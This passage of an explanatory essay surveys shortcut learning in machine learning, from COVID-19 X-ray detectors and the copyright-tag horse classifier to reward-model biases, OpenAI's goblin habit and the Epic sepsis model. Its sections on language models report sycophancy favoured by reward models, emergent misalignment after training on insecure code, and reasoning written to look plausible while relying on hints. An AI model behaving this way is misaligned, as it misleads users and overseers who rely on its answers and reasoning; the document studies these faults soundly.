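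The researchers considered explanations other than a spurious association. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. Some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, which might have made the Spanish test unfairly hard, but the gap remained when only images with visible signs of disease counted as positive.

The researchers then used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The heatmaps often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows and image edges, and sometimes the lungs. They also used networks that redraw a negative X-ray to resemble a positive one. These networks changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers.

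DeGrave and colleagues tested the COVID-19 detectors most directly by changing the cues by hand, as Pfungst did when he stayed bent forward and Hans kept tapping. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted towards the label that each marker usually accompanied. The shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also made the detectors more likely to predict COVID-19.

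Some cues, including the patient's position in the picture, work in both collections. The half of the performance that remained on the Spanish images may therefore come partly from cues unrelated to disease. The researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the detectors' performance. They tested detectors they had built themselves. Their results cast strong doubt on published systems with the same design and data, but they did not examine those systems directly.

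*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19* later examined several collections with models that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections made by medical professionals. One of these three came from the Spanish project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images. The two results are compatible, because images in a collection can be consistent in sharpness and still differ in how patients were standing.

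A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of X-ray and scan models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists cases outside lung imaging, including a melanoma detector influenced by surgeons' pen marks on the skin and a hip-fracture system that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray.

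### The copyright tag on the horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare systems that recognise 20 kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two of these systems: a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture. They measured average precision, which is high when a system ranks pictures of the right object above the rest. For horses, the two scored almost the same, with 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the older classifier.

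The older classifier scored 12 points lower than the newer one across all 20 objects combined. It matched the newer one on chairs and sofas as well as horses, so its result on horses was less likely to look suspicious.

Heatmaps showed that the neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where some pictures had a copyright tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

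Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so the tag cannot explain the classifier's whole score. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the classifier's heatmaps into groups and found that it also recognised horses with riders, and the hurdles at riding competitions. That score, 80.5 per cent, is well below the near-perfect recognition that some later accounts describe.

The neural network had a separate fault, which was that it used a plain blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. It needed square pictures, so the developers filled the space around oblong ones by repeating the pixels at the edge, and for aeroplanes this usually produced such a border. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps one by one and found it only by grouping them. The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade in one of the field's standard collections, presumably because hardly anyone looks through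 thousands of photographs.

### Models trained without labels

The models described so far learned from labelled examples. Many current systems start from a model trained without labels for any particular task, for example by matching pictures to their accompanying text. Developers then add a small classifier for their own task. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the first model can already depend on accidental cues, and every classifier built on it may inherit that dependence.

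Researchers tested PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, by adding a classifier for COVID-19. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. The test images came from two sources. The model correctly classified every image from NIH, all of which were negative. The images from the other source were more varied and included both positive and negative cases, and there it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the negative ones. The researchers then used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For two COVID-19 images, the similarity came from text printed on both. This analysis did not require knowing which source an image came from.

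CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and text, had a similar weakness. A classifier built on it distinguished types of truck with 85.0 per cent accuracy, which fell to 80.5 per cent when the researchers put the same logo on every picture. Two models that learn by comparing altered versions of the same picture relied on the truck itself, but in pictures of fish they relied more on the people than on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the fault largely to the training method, because models trained differently relied on different cues in the same pictures.

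Defects in manufactured goods are rare and varied, so inspection systems are often trained only on pictures of flawless products and flag anything that looks different. Researchers built a simple detector that compares a new picture with the most similar flawless ones, pixel by pixel, and adds up the squared differences. It worked well for five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, and missed only 4 per cent of defects.

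Part of its score, however, came from very fine detail in the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector flags any score above 10, and that a scratched bottle gets 8 points for the scratch and 4 for background detail. If new software at the factory makes the pictures smoother, the bottle loses the 4 background points and passes. The researchers made such a change by replacing the method that shrinks the pictures with a better one, and the detector then missed 26 per cent of defects. A more sophisticated detector also got worse. The tests show that an improvement in image quality can be enough to cause a failure, but they used a public set of photographs, so they do not show how often this happens in factories.

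### The tank story

The best-known example of a spurious association probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It classified every held-out photograph correctly but failed on new ones, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which disagree about the decade, the kind of tank, which pictures were sunny and how anyone discovered the problem. None leads to a report of the experiment. The earliest printed version it found, from 1992, calls the story a "legend". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who co-wrote that version, told the story without that word in a book he published the same year. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to trace the story, arrived at the same 1992 text.

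The tank story probably began with a question at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had commented that one picture was plainly taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dark. He did not say that anyone had checked. A project from that period looked for tanks in aerial photographs, but according to its reports, a processing step removed differences in overall brightness. If that was the project Fredkin heard about, his explanation was probably wrong.

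In a similar story, which is true but often misunderstood, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that people exaggerate the problem. Modern image networks usually train first on a large and varied set of photographs, which makes them unlikely to depend on brightness alone. That is reasonable for brightness, but the networks in Zech's and DeGrave's studies began this way and still learned other accidental cues. The essay adds that models usually get worse on new data without becoming useless. This is true of the pneumonia network, whose AUC of 0.815 in Indiana is far better than chance.

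### How the researchers found the cues

| Case | Accidental cue | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk (Caruana and colleagues) | History of asthma | A readable model, and a rule odd enough to question |
| Pneumonia on X-rays (Zech and colleagues) | Hospital | Outside data, then experiments with the pneumonia rate |
| COVID-19 on X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | Markers and patient position | Outside data, then heatmaps and altered images |
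| Horses (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | Copyright tag | Heatmaps, then altered images |
| COVID-19 on X-rays (Kauffmann and colleagues) | Printed text | Separate scores for each source, and an analysis of similarity |
| Product defects (Kauffmann and colleagues) | Fine background detail | Heatmaps, then a change in image processing |

In every case, people found the problem by looking beyond the score on an ordinary held-out test set. Outside data showed that the X-ray networks had a problem, but the researchers needed further experiments to identify the cue responsible. The readable model and the heatmaps pointed to a cue without outside data, but a person still had to recognise that the cue was wrong.

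The copyright tag was easy to recognize as a spurious cue, and the asthma rule contradicted what every doctor on the project believed. It was partly luck that the rule-based model learned a pattern nobody could accept. The patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease came from the same project and had the same likely cause, but they went unnoticed for about twenty years. The documented cases may therefore over-represent cues that look absurd once seen, since a medically plausible cue could pass the same inspection.

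## Do large language models have the same fault?

Large language models also learn spurious associations, from their training text and from the human preferences that developers use to shape their answers. Most of the evidence comes from tests designed to detect reliance on a particular cue. It shows that current models have the fault, but not how often it causes wrong answers in ordinary use.

### Answering from half the question

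The clearest early cases came from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build large training sets, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35 per cent of the time. But it labelled 67 per cent of the examples correctly in one collection, SNLI, and about 53 per cent in another, MultiNLI.

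The clues came from the workers' habits. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote as the contradiction that she is not taking money for them. Words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" were signs of a contradiction throughout the data. To write a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a purpose, such as that the woman was selling the sticks to provide for her family. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits, because one of their examples had puppies running "to catch a stick". Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts.

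Models that read both sentences also benefited from the artifacts. The best of three scored 86.5 per cent on SNLI overall, 93.4 per cent on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7 per cent on the rest. The last figure is still about twice the score for guessing, so this model used more than telltale words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a different cue, the word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and 261 broke it. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those with one more simple rule.

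The researchers built a test called HANS, in which the overlap rule fails half the time. It fails, for example, on the pair "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT and three other models that did well on MultiNLI were nearly always right when the rule worked. When it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, although guessing would have given 50 per cent. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped the subject and object, as the example does. *UNMASK* (2026) reports similar results for a standard BERT model, which scored 84.6 per cent on MultiNLI but 9.5 per cent, give or take 9.8 points, on the overlap pairs where the rule fails.

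### The same cues in newer models

Replacing the paid workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) made this replacement and found that classifiers that saw only the hypotheses still did well.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models by deleting words from the questions. Without nouns, many MultiNLI questions are difficult or impossible for a person to answer. The researchers measured how much of a model's performance above chance remained:

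R = 100 × (s − c) / (s₀ − c)

Here s is the accuracy on the altered questions, s₀ the accuracy on the intact ones and c the accuracy of guessing. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got 88.9 per cent of intact MultiNLI questions right and still got about 68 per cent right when the nouns were removed, which gives an R of 63. On ANLI, a collection whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, its R was only 29. Across the seven models that answered without first reasoning, R ranged from 36 to 70 on MultiNLI and from 14 to 29 on ANLI.

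MultiNLI has been public for years, so the models might have memorised it. The researchers searched the public training text of OLMo, an open model, for premises from both MultiNLI and ANLI. They found about 72 per cent of those from the first part of ANLI but only 21 per cent of those from MultiNLI. If memorisation explained the results, models should have coped better with ANLI than with MultiNLI. Questions whose premises appeared in the training text also lost about as much accuracy as the others.

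Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this more directly with new questions based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They used two other language models to write 168 questions in MultiNLI's style and 148 without MultiNLI's best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. The table gives R for each model under two kinds of deletion.

| Model | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: few cues | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: few cues |
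|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

Without nouns, all seven models tested did better on the questions in MultiNLI's style. The advantage reversed in every model when only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words such as "not" and "never". This is good evidence that the models were using those words.

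However, the models were right on 93 to 98 per cent of the intact questions with few cues, so they can make the inference when they have the whole sentence. The deletions show that they use the cues when better information is missing. BERT, by contrast, failed on intact sentences. The new questions also have weaknesses, since a single volunteer checked most of them and the ones with few cues had longer hypotheses.

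Answering without the evidence is not always a fault. On yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their performance after researchers removed the passages containing the answers. The questions had no similar cues, so the models probably knew many of the answers already.

### Sentence structure as a cue

Some grammatical patterns are common in texts on one subject and rare in others. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models treat such a pattern as a sign of the subject. In their main example, a model answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but makes no sense.

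The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. They used 21,606 examples based on facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The sentences stated only that two things were related, so that the wording would not give away the subject.

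After training, they tested several versions of each sentence, first in its usual pattern and then in one that belonged to another subject. These are the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters:

| Version of the sentence | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wording used in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
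| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference. With another subject's pattern, the model gave fewer than half as many right answers, even though the sentence still stated the same relationship. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 51 and 41 percentage points in the same comparison, so the largest model did no better.

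The result for random words is much weaker than the Paris example suggests, because the model seldom got the answer from the pattern alone. The design probably also exaggerates the pattern's effect. Paris is linked to both France and Europe, and the sentences did not specify a relationship, so only the pattern indicated which fact the researchers wanted. An ordinary question usually states the relationship in words.

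Shaib and colleagues also tested models without training them further. In one task, the models judged whether a tweet was positive or negative. For each tweet, the researchers tried several standard prompts, separated those that produced a right answer from those that did not, and reworded both groups with synonyms. After the rewording, OLMo-2-7B was right 85 per cent of the time with the prompts that had worked and 48 per cent with those that had not. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69 and 36 per cent respectively, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 33 per cent with both.

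This comparison has a selection problem. A prompt that worked once will probably work again with synonyms, whatever the reason, so a gap could appear even in a model that ignored grammar. The researchers also call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the prompts. The experiment with the Wikipedia facts is stronger evidence. It shows what models can learn from data with a strong association, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training has this effect.

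### Reward models

After learning from text, most chat models go through further training based on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score. They then adjust the chat model so that its answers score well. The usual formula for the reward model converts a difference in scores into a probability:

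P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose that people choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and that the reward model can measure only length. It fits their choices best if it scores the longer answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The data do not record why people preferred the longer answer. They may have wanted the extra detail or taken length as a sign of effort.

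The next stage can strengthen this bias. People would still choose the shorter answer 40 per cent of the time, but training to maximise the score favours the longer one whenever the two are otherwise equal.

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so length is only partly a spurious cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real quality. Reward biases can also be linked. In one experiment the paper describes, training a chat model to exploit either length or agreement with the user also increased its use of the other.

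Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a standard ranking. To test for length bias, they paired a wrong answer to a maths problem with a right answer of about 170 words, and then with a padded version of the right answer that averaged 477 words. The oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short right answer but usually chose the right answer when it was padded. Several of the newer models were less likely to choose the right answer when it was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

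The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it came with an expression of doubt. Training a chat model on such scores would make it more likely to sound certain, whether or not it was right.

Fein and colleagues found smaller effects of style. Scores rose or fell slightly depending on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of these models.

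Agreement with the user is a more serious problem, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. To measure it, Fein and colleagues took only questions that a reward model had judged correctly, added an answer suggested by the user, and recorded how often the reward model then favored that answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
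| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A user's wrong suggestion changed the judgement of AllenAI's reward model from right to wrong in 58 per cent of cases. DeBERTa's figures are harder to interpret. Even a right suggestion reduced its accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent, so suggestions of any kind may have interfered with its judgements. Of the two Skywork-Qwen models, which were trained by the same procedure, the larger agreed with wrong suggestions less often, but still did so about a quarter of the time.

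For each of many questions, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares 64 answers that agree with a user's mistake to 64 that correct it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on a significant share of the questions. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of single answers, where the agreeing answer might happen to be better written.

Written rules against flattery do not necessarily prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for a list of traits, with the weights fitted to choices Google's Gemma made when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. That constitution discourages sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, but the weight for sycophancy still came out positive. Gemma may not have favoured flattery itself, because flattering answers may share some other quality that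 Gemma did favour and that was missing from the list.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in the company's models back to a reward. The models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. Responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

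OpenAI compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, and mentions of goblins had apparently come to count as a sign of it.

The company used this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit appears in more of a model's outputs, some of which then become training examples. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

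OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. For GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, not to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request (quoted in Willison, 2026).

OpenAI produced these figures from data that outsiders do not have, but comparing outputs for the same task gives fairly direct evidence about the reward. Users and employees complained about the word "goblin" because it was so odd, whereas a slight preference for one kind of financial advice could have spread unnoticed.

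### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can cause more serious changes in its behavior outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The model has learned a way of behaving and applies it too widely. "Spurious association" doesn't quite describe this, because a question about family life has nothing like the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

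Underspecification is a better description, because the examples of insecure code fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests". As with Watson's answer of "Toronto", part of the fault is that the model gives too little weight to a valid cue, in this case whether the request is about code.

If the training data fit both a narrow rule and a broader one, we might expect some training runs to learn the narrow rule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such runs by varying the learning schedule for one narrow task. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the training examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. Training may therefore favour the broader rule, much as it favours simple cues, though results from one task are weak evidence.

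The misbehaviour also varied between questions. The researchers could partly predict how a fine-tuned model would respond to a question by looking at its internal activity on that question before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed this activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated questions. Both results suggest that the outcome depends partly on what the model had learned before the narrow training.

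A developer who searched the code examples for a suspicious cue would probably find nothing wrong with how the model performed its task. The fault would appear only in questions on other subjects, which a programming test would not normally cover.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Some early evidence suggested that increasing a model's size could make the fault worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. That result is several years old, and newer models differ in their training as well as their size.

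In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 language models, most of them from 2026, on 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree. They changed one feature of a scenario at a time and measured how far each model's choices shifted. The features included each source's record of accuracy and the order of the reports in the text, which they varied separately from the order of the events. The table shows the shifts in percentage points, ignoring direction. The last column gives accuracy after a trusted record had settled the disagreement.

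| Model | Shift when the text order changed | Shift when the sources swapped records | Accuracy with a trusted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.8 | 0.3 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.1 | 4.0 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.2 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.3 | 33.0 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 100.0 | 100% |

Size alone did not make Qwen less sensitive to the order of the text. The choices of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 shifted about twice as much as those of the 9-billion version, and in the opposite direction. Later versions of the same size as the larger model shifted much less, so changes in training probably mattered more than size. GPT-6 Sol's choices hardly depended on the order at all, so a current model can be almost free of this bias. The researchers did not trace the bias to an association in the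 training data, so it may have another cause.

Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the more reliable source 99.5 per cent of the time, yet swapping the sources' track records had no overall effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source with the better track record. The disagreements between the sources have no official right answer, but it is hard to defend ignoring a source's reliability after identifying it. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this difference between the models, since both scored 100 per cent when a trusted record settled the disagreement.

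The study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis included only one reasoning model, a type that works through a problem step by step before answering. Without nouns, this model, xAI's Grok 4.7, kept 43 per cent of its performance on MultiNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI, nearly closing the large gap found in the other models. This could mean that reasoning had removed the dependence on MultiNLI's cues.

The results on the newly written questions, by contrast, show that reasoning had not stopped Grok from using the cues. It kept 50 per cent of its performance on the questions in MultiNLI's style and 42 per cent on those with few cues. Among the questions in MultiNLI's style, its accuracy fell by 22.7 percentage points less on those that a hypothesis-only classifier could answer than on the rest. However, Grok is only one model, and its results on MultiNLI and ANLI come from only 400 questions each.

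A model can write plausible steps that it did not use to reach its answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as relying on a hint or loophole while still writing a plausible explanation. The test is whether removing the hint makes a right answer wrong. If it does, the answer depended on the hint, however good the explanation looked.

Training a model to reason can also teach it shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on stories about what characters know and believe, using a dataset that contained shortcuts. Judges scored these models' written reasoning lower than that of models without this training that were simply prompted to think step by step. Models trained on clean data did far better. The problem occurred with both supervised and reinforcement training, which suggests that the data caused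 it rather than the training method. These models are too small to settle how the best current systems behave.

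## Why does ordinary management miss it?

Most managers see a few figures about a model's answers, some complaints and their colleagues' approvals of the system, but never the individual answers. All of these can look fine while the model fails on a small group of cases, because each either averages over many cases or depends on someone recognising a wrong answer. This happened in different ways with a sepsis alarm in American hospitals, IBM's cancer adviser and an update to ChatGPT.

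### What managers watch

A headline metric, such as average accuracy or the share of satisfied users, hides failures in small groups, just as a test score does. Once a system is in use, managers mostly watch the metric for change, and they worry when this week's figure is clearly below last week's. A fault present from the first day is already part of the normal level, so it never causes a drop. Most new inputs also have no labels, so the dashboard often shows something easier to count than accuracy, such as how often people click a thumbs-up button.

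Complaints concern individual cases, so averaging does not hide them. But people can complain about a model only if they know that an answer was wrong and that a model gave it. A patient whose illness a model missed may not know that the hospital uses one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system answers a million requests a day and gets 6 per cent of them wrong, and that one wrong answer in 50 leads to a complaint. That produces 1,200 complaints a day. If a subgroup makes up 0.1 per cent of requests and the system fails on half of them, about ten of those complaints concern the subgroup. To find the problem, somebody would have to read all 1,200 and notice what the ten had in common.

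Requiring more people to approve a release adds little protection when they all rely on the same test report. If the report does not mention the affected subgroup, five approvers are no more likely to notice the problem than one. Extra sign-offs are more useful for problems that one of the approvers is well placed to see, such as a missing privacy notice.

A reviewer who spot-checks 50 random answers has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing any case from a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of inputs. Even then, the reviewer will notice a problem only if the answer looks wrong, and most answers based on a spurious cue are right, as they were when a model identified horse pictures by a copyright tag. Reviewers also tend to check what the system flags, because that is what reaches them. A nurse who looks into a hundred alarms learns how many were false, but nothing about the patients for whom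 no alarm sounded.

### The human reviewer

Many organisations have a person check each of the model's answers. This protects against a fault only if the reviewer sometimes overrules the model, and even a careful reviewer has good reason to defer to a model that is usually right.

A model might answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a reviewer working alone 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, only the model is right in 14.25 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.15), and only the reviewer is right in 4.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.85). These are the cases in which they disagree, so the model is right in 77 per cent of disagreements, and a reviewer who always defers to the model will be right more often than one who never does.

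By the same calculation, on a subgroup where the model is right only 30 per cent of the time, the reviewer is right in 93 per cent of disagreements and should overrule the model. But a reviewer who does not know that the subgroup exists has only the overall record to go by, and that record supports deferring to the model.

When reviewers defer to the model, the records also lose evidence of its errors. If reviewers wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's, they would disagree with it on 64 per cent of cases in the subgroup, compared with 18.5 per cent elsewhere. A manager could then look for kinds of cases with unusually many disagreements. If reviewers see the model's answer first and accept it, the records show agreement everywhere.

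This arithmetic shows why deference can be reasonable, but it does not measure how much real reviewers defer. They may defer more than the calculation justifies, or they may be short of time. Some reported evidence suggests that deference depends on expertise. A STAT investigation, published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that hospitals with fewer specialists relied more on Watson for Oncology's advice. Those hospitals were presumably also the least able to recognise bad advice.

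### Faults without a faulty part

Testing a system's parts one at a time, as managers in other fields often do to find faults, works less well for machine learning. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues described the problem as a hidden form of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make a system harder to maintain later. According to the summary in *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020), they argue that the learning code is only a small part of a system that also collects and checks data, extracts features and delivers predictions. These parts come to depend on each other in undocumented ways, so a small change in one can have unnoticed effects elsewhere.

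The model itself is also entangled. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) gives the principle as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A linear model with two inputs is enough to show why. Suppose it predicts sepsis from fever and from orders for antibiotics, with both inputs and the outcome scaled to have the same spread. The weight that fits best for fever is

b₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

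where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of fever and antibiotic orders with sepsis, and ρ is their correlation with each other. With invented values of r₁ = 0.5, r₂ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the weight on fever is 0.27. If the hospital removes antibiotic orders from the data and retrains the model, the weight on fever rises to 0.5. Nobody changed how the hospital measures fever, and fever is no more closely related to sepsis than before. A large network has millions of such weights, and each one depends on the others.

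Now suppose the hospital keeps both inputs and starts giving antibiotics to everyone before surgery. Healthy surgical patients suddenly get higher sepsis scores. The policy is sensible, the records are accurate and the model computes what it did before. An engineer who tests each part will find nothing to repair, because the fault lies in an association that the new policy broke.

*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* also warns that undeclared consumers, people or programs that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge, can create feedback loops. For example, if a sepsis alarm prompts doctors to order antibiotics and the hospital later counts antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis, the alarm helps create the evidence that seems to confirm it.

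### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis early. The model is a form of logistic regression that repeatedly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

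Outside researchers published a test of it three years later, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients, 7 per cent of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not treated promptly.

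Much of the gap between the two figures comes from how success was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis. A manager comparing Epic's score with a rival's would have had no reason to ask about the definition.

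A spot check could have exposed the weakness, but only if it included patients without alerts. There were no alerts in 31,484 of the Michigan stays, and 1,709 of those patients (5.4 per cent) had sepsis. The rate among all patients was 6.6 per cent, so the absence of an alert was little evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. Among patients with an alert, 12 per cent had sepsis, so a hospital that reviewed only the alerts would have noticed many false alarms. It might have accepted them as necessary for catching most cases, since any sensitive alarm produces them.

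Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model was picking up clinicians' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already believed. The researchers evaluated the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the later predictions. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as the first signs that a doctor suspected sepsis.

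| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

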